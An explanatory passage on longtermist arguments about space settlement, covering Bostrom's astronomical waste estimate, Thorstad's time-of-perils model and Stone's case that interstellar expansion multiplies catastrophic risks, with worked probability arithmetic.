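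80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that long delays are probably unrealistic, because companies want profits and governments fear that rivals will dominate space. It argues that a more promising approach is to agree in advance on how to allocate property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons. All these proposals would make only a small difference, since a powerful enough country could ignore them. But they require few resources, and a clear rule would give other countries grounds to object while they could still act.

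### The size of the future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* starts from the enormous number of people that other stars could support. By its estimate, every century of delay in settling the local supercluster costs about 10^38 potential lives. This sounds like an argument for starting as soon as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Stars last for billions of years, so delay wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. If the resources last a billion years, losing 1 percent of that time means a delay of

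0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be justified if it lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million. The argument makes avoiding a catastrophe more important, but it isn't a reason to start any space project now.

The argument also depends on counting people who might never exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today would put more weight on speed, because a long delay could mean those people miss the benefits. But they would also have plenty of reason to prevent extinction, since a 1% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Most decisions about AI safety are the same whether or not the calculation includes settling other galaxies.

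Thorstad has challenged the assumption that the future will be long. *Space settlement and the time of perils* summarises the argument: if the danger of extinction is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to fill the stars. Suppose that each century has a risk r of extinction and that every century humanity survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ... = (1 − r)/r.

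If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, the expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century however high or low r is.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If this century's risk is 20 percent and each later century's risk is one in 10,000, a future that gets through this century is worth about 10,000 centuries, and removing the present risk is worth about 2,000. The astronomical argument therefore works only if the danger falls to a very low level and stays there. Some people hope that spreading to other planets would achieve this, since no single disaster could then reach everyone.

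### Whether settling the stars creates new dangers

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that spreading out could do the reverse. It protects people from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but it also multiplies the number of independent societies that could start something unstoppable. If each of N settlements has a chance q of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

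1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at one in a million, a million settlements give a 63 percent chance, and ten million make it almost certain.

Stone lists ten possible dangers and guesses how likely it is that each one is real and could destroy a civilisation spanning the galaxy.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that hunt other life | 100 percent | 75 percent |
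| Hostile superintelligence | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| Conflict with aliens | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| Vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that spreads at light speed | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20 percent | 80 percent |

If the guesses are independent, the first three rows alone give a 98 percent chance that at least one such danger is real. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* disputes those same rows, saying that a society with even one Dyson swarm would be practically invulnerable to anything that didn't overturn known physics. Stone himself has guessed that a star system with a swarm could hold off an attacker that used five times as much energy.

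Another commenter, on a copy of the essay, argues that probes flying apart at close to light speed could never all be destroyed. That is a good argument if the threat is hunting machines, because, as Wiley argued, they would never catch the fastest probes. But vacuum decay spreads at light speed, so it would catch the probes unless the expansion of space had already carried them out of reach.

Strong defences would also have a drawback, because if no star system can conquer another, no outside force can stop a society that tortures the minds in its computers. Stone therefore wants settlement to wait until there is a system of government that could prevent such dangers. One suggestion is to send AI monitors with every mission. But any authority able to watch every settlement for billions of years could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Stone also acknowledges that a world government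 set up to prevent interstellar travel might last so long that civilisation stagnated.
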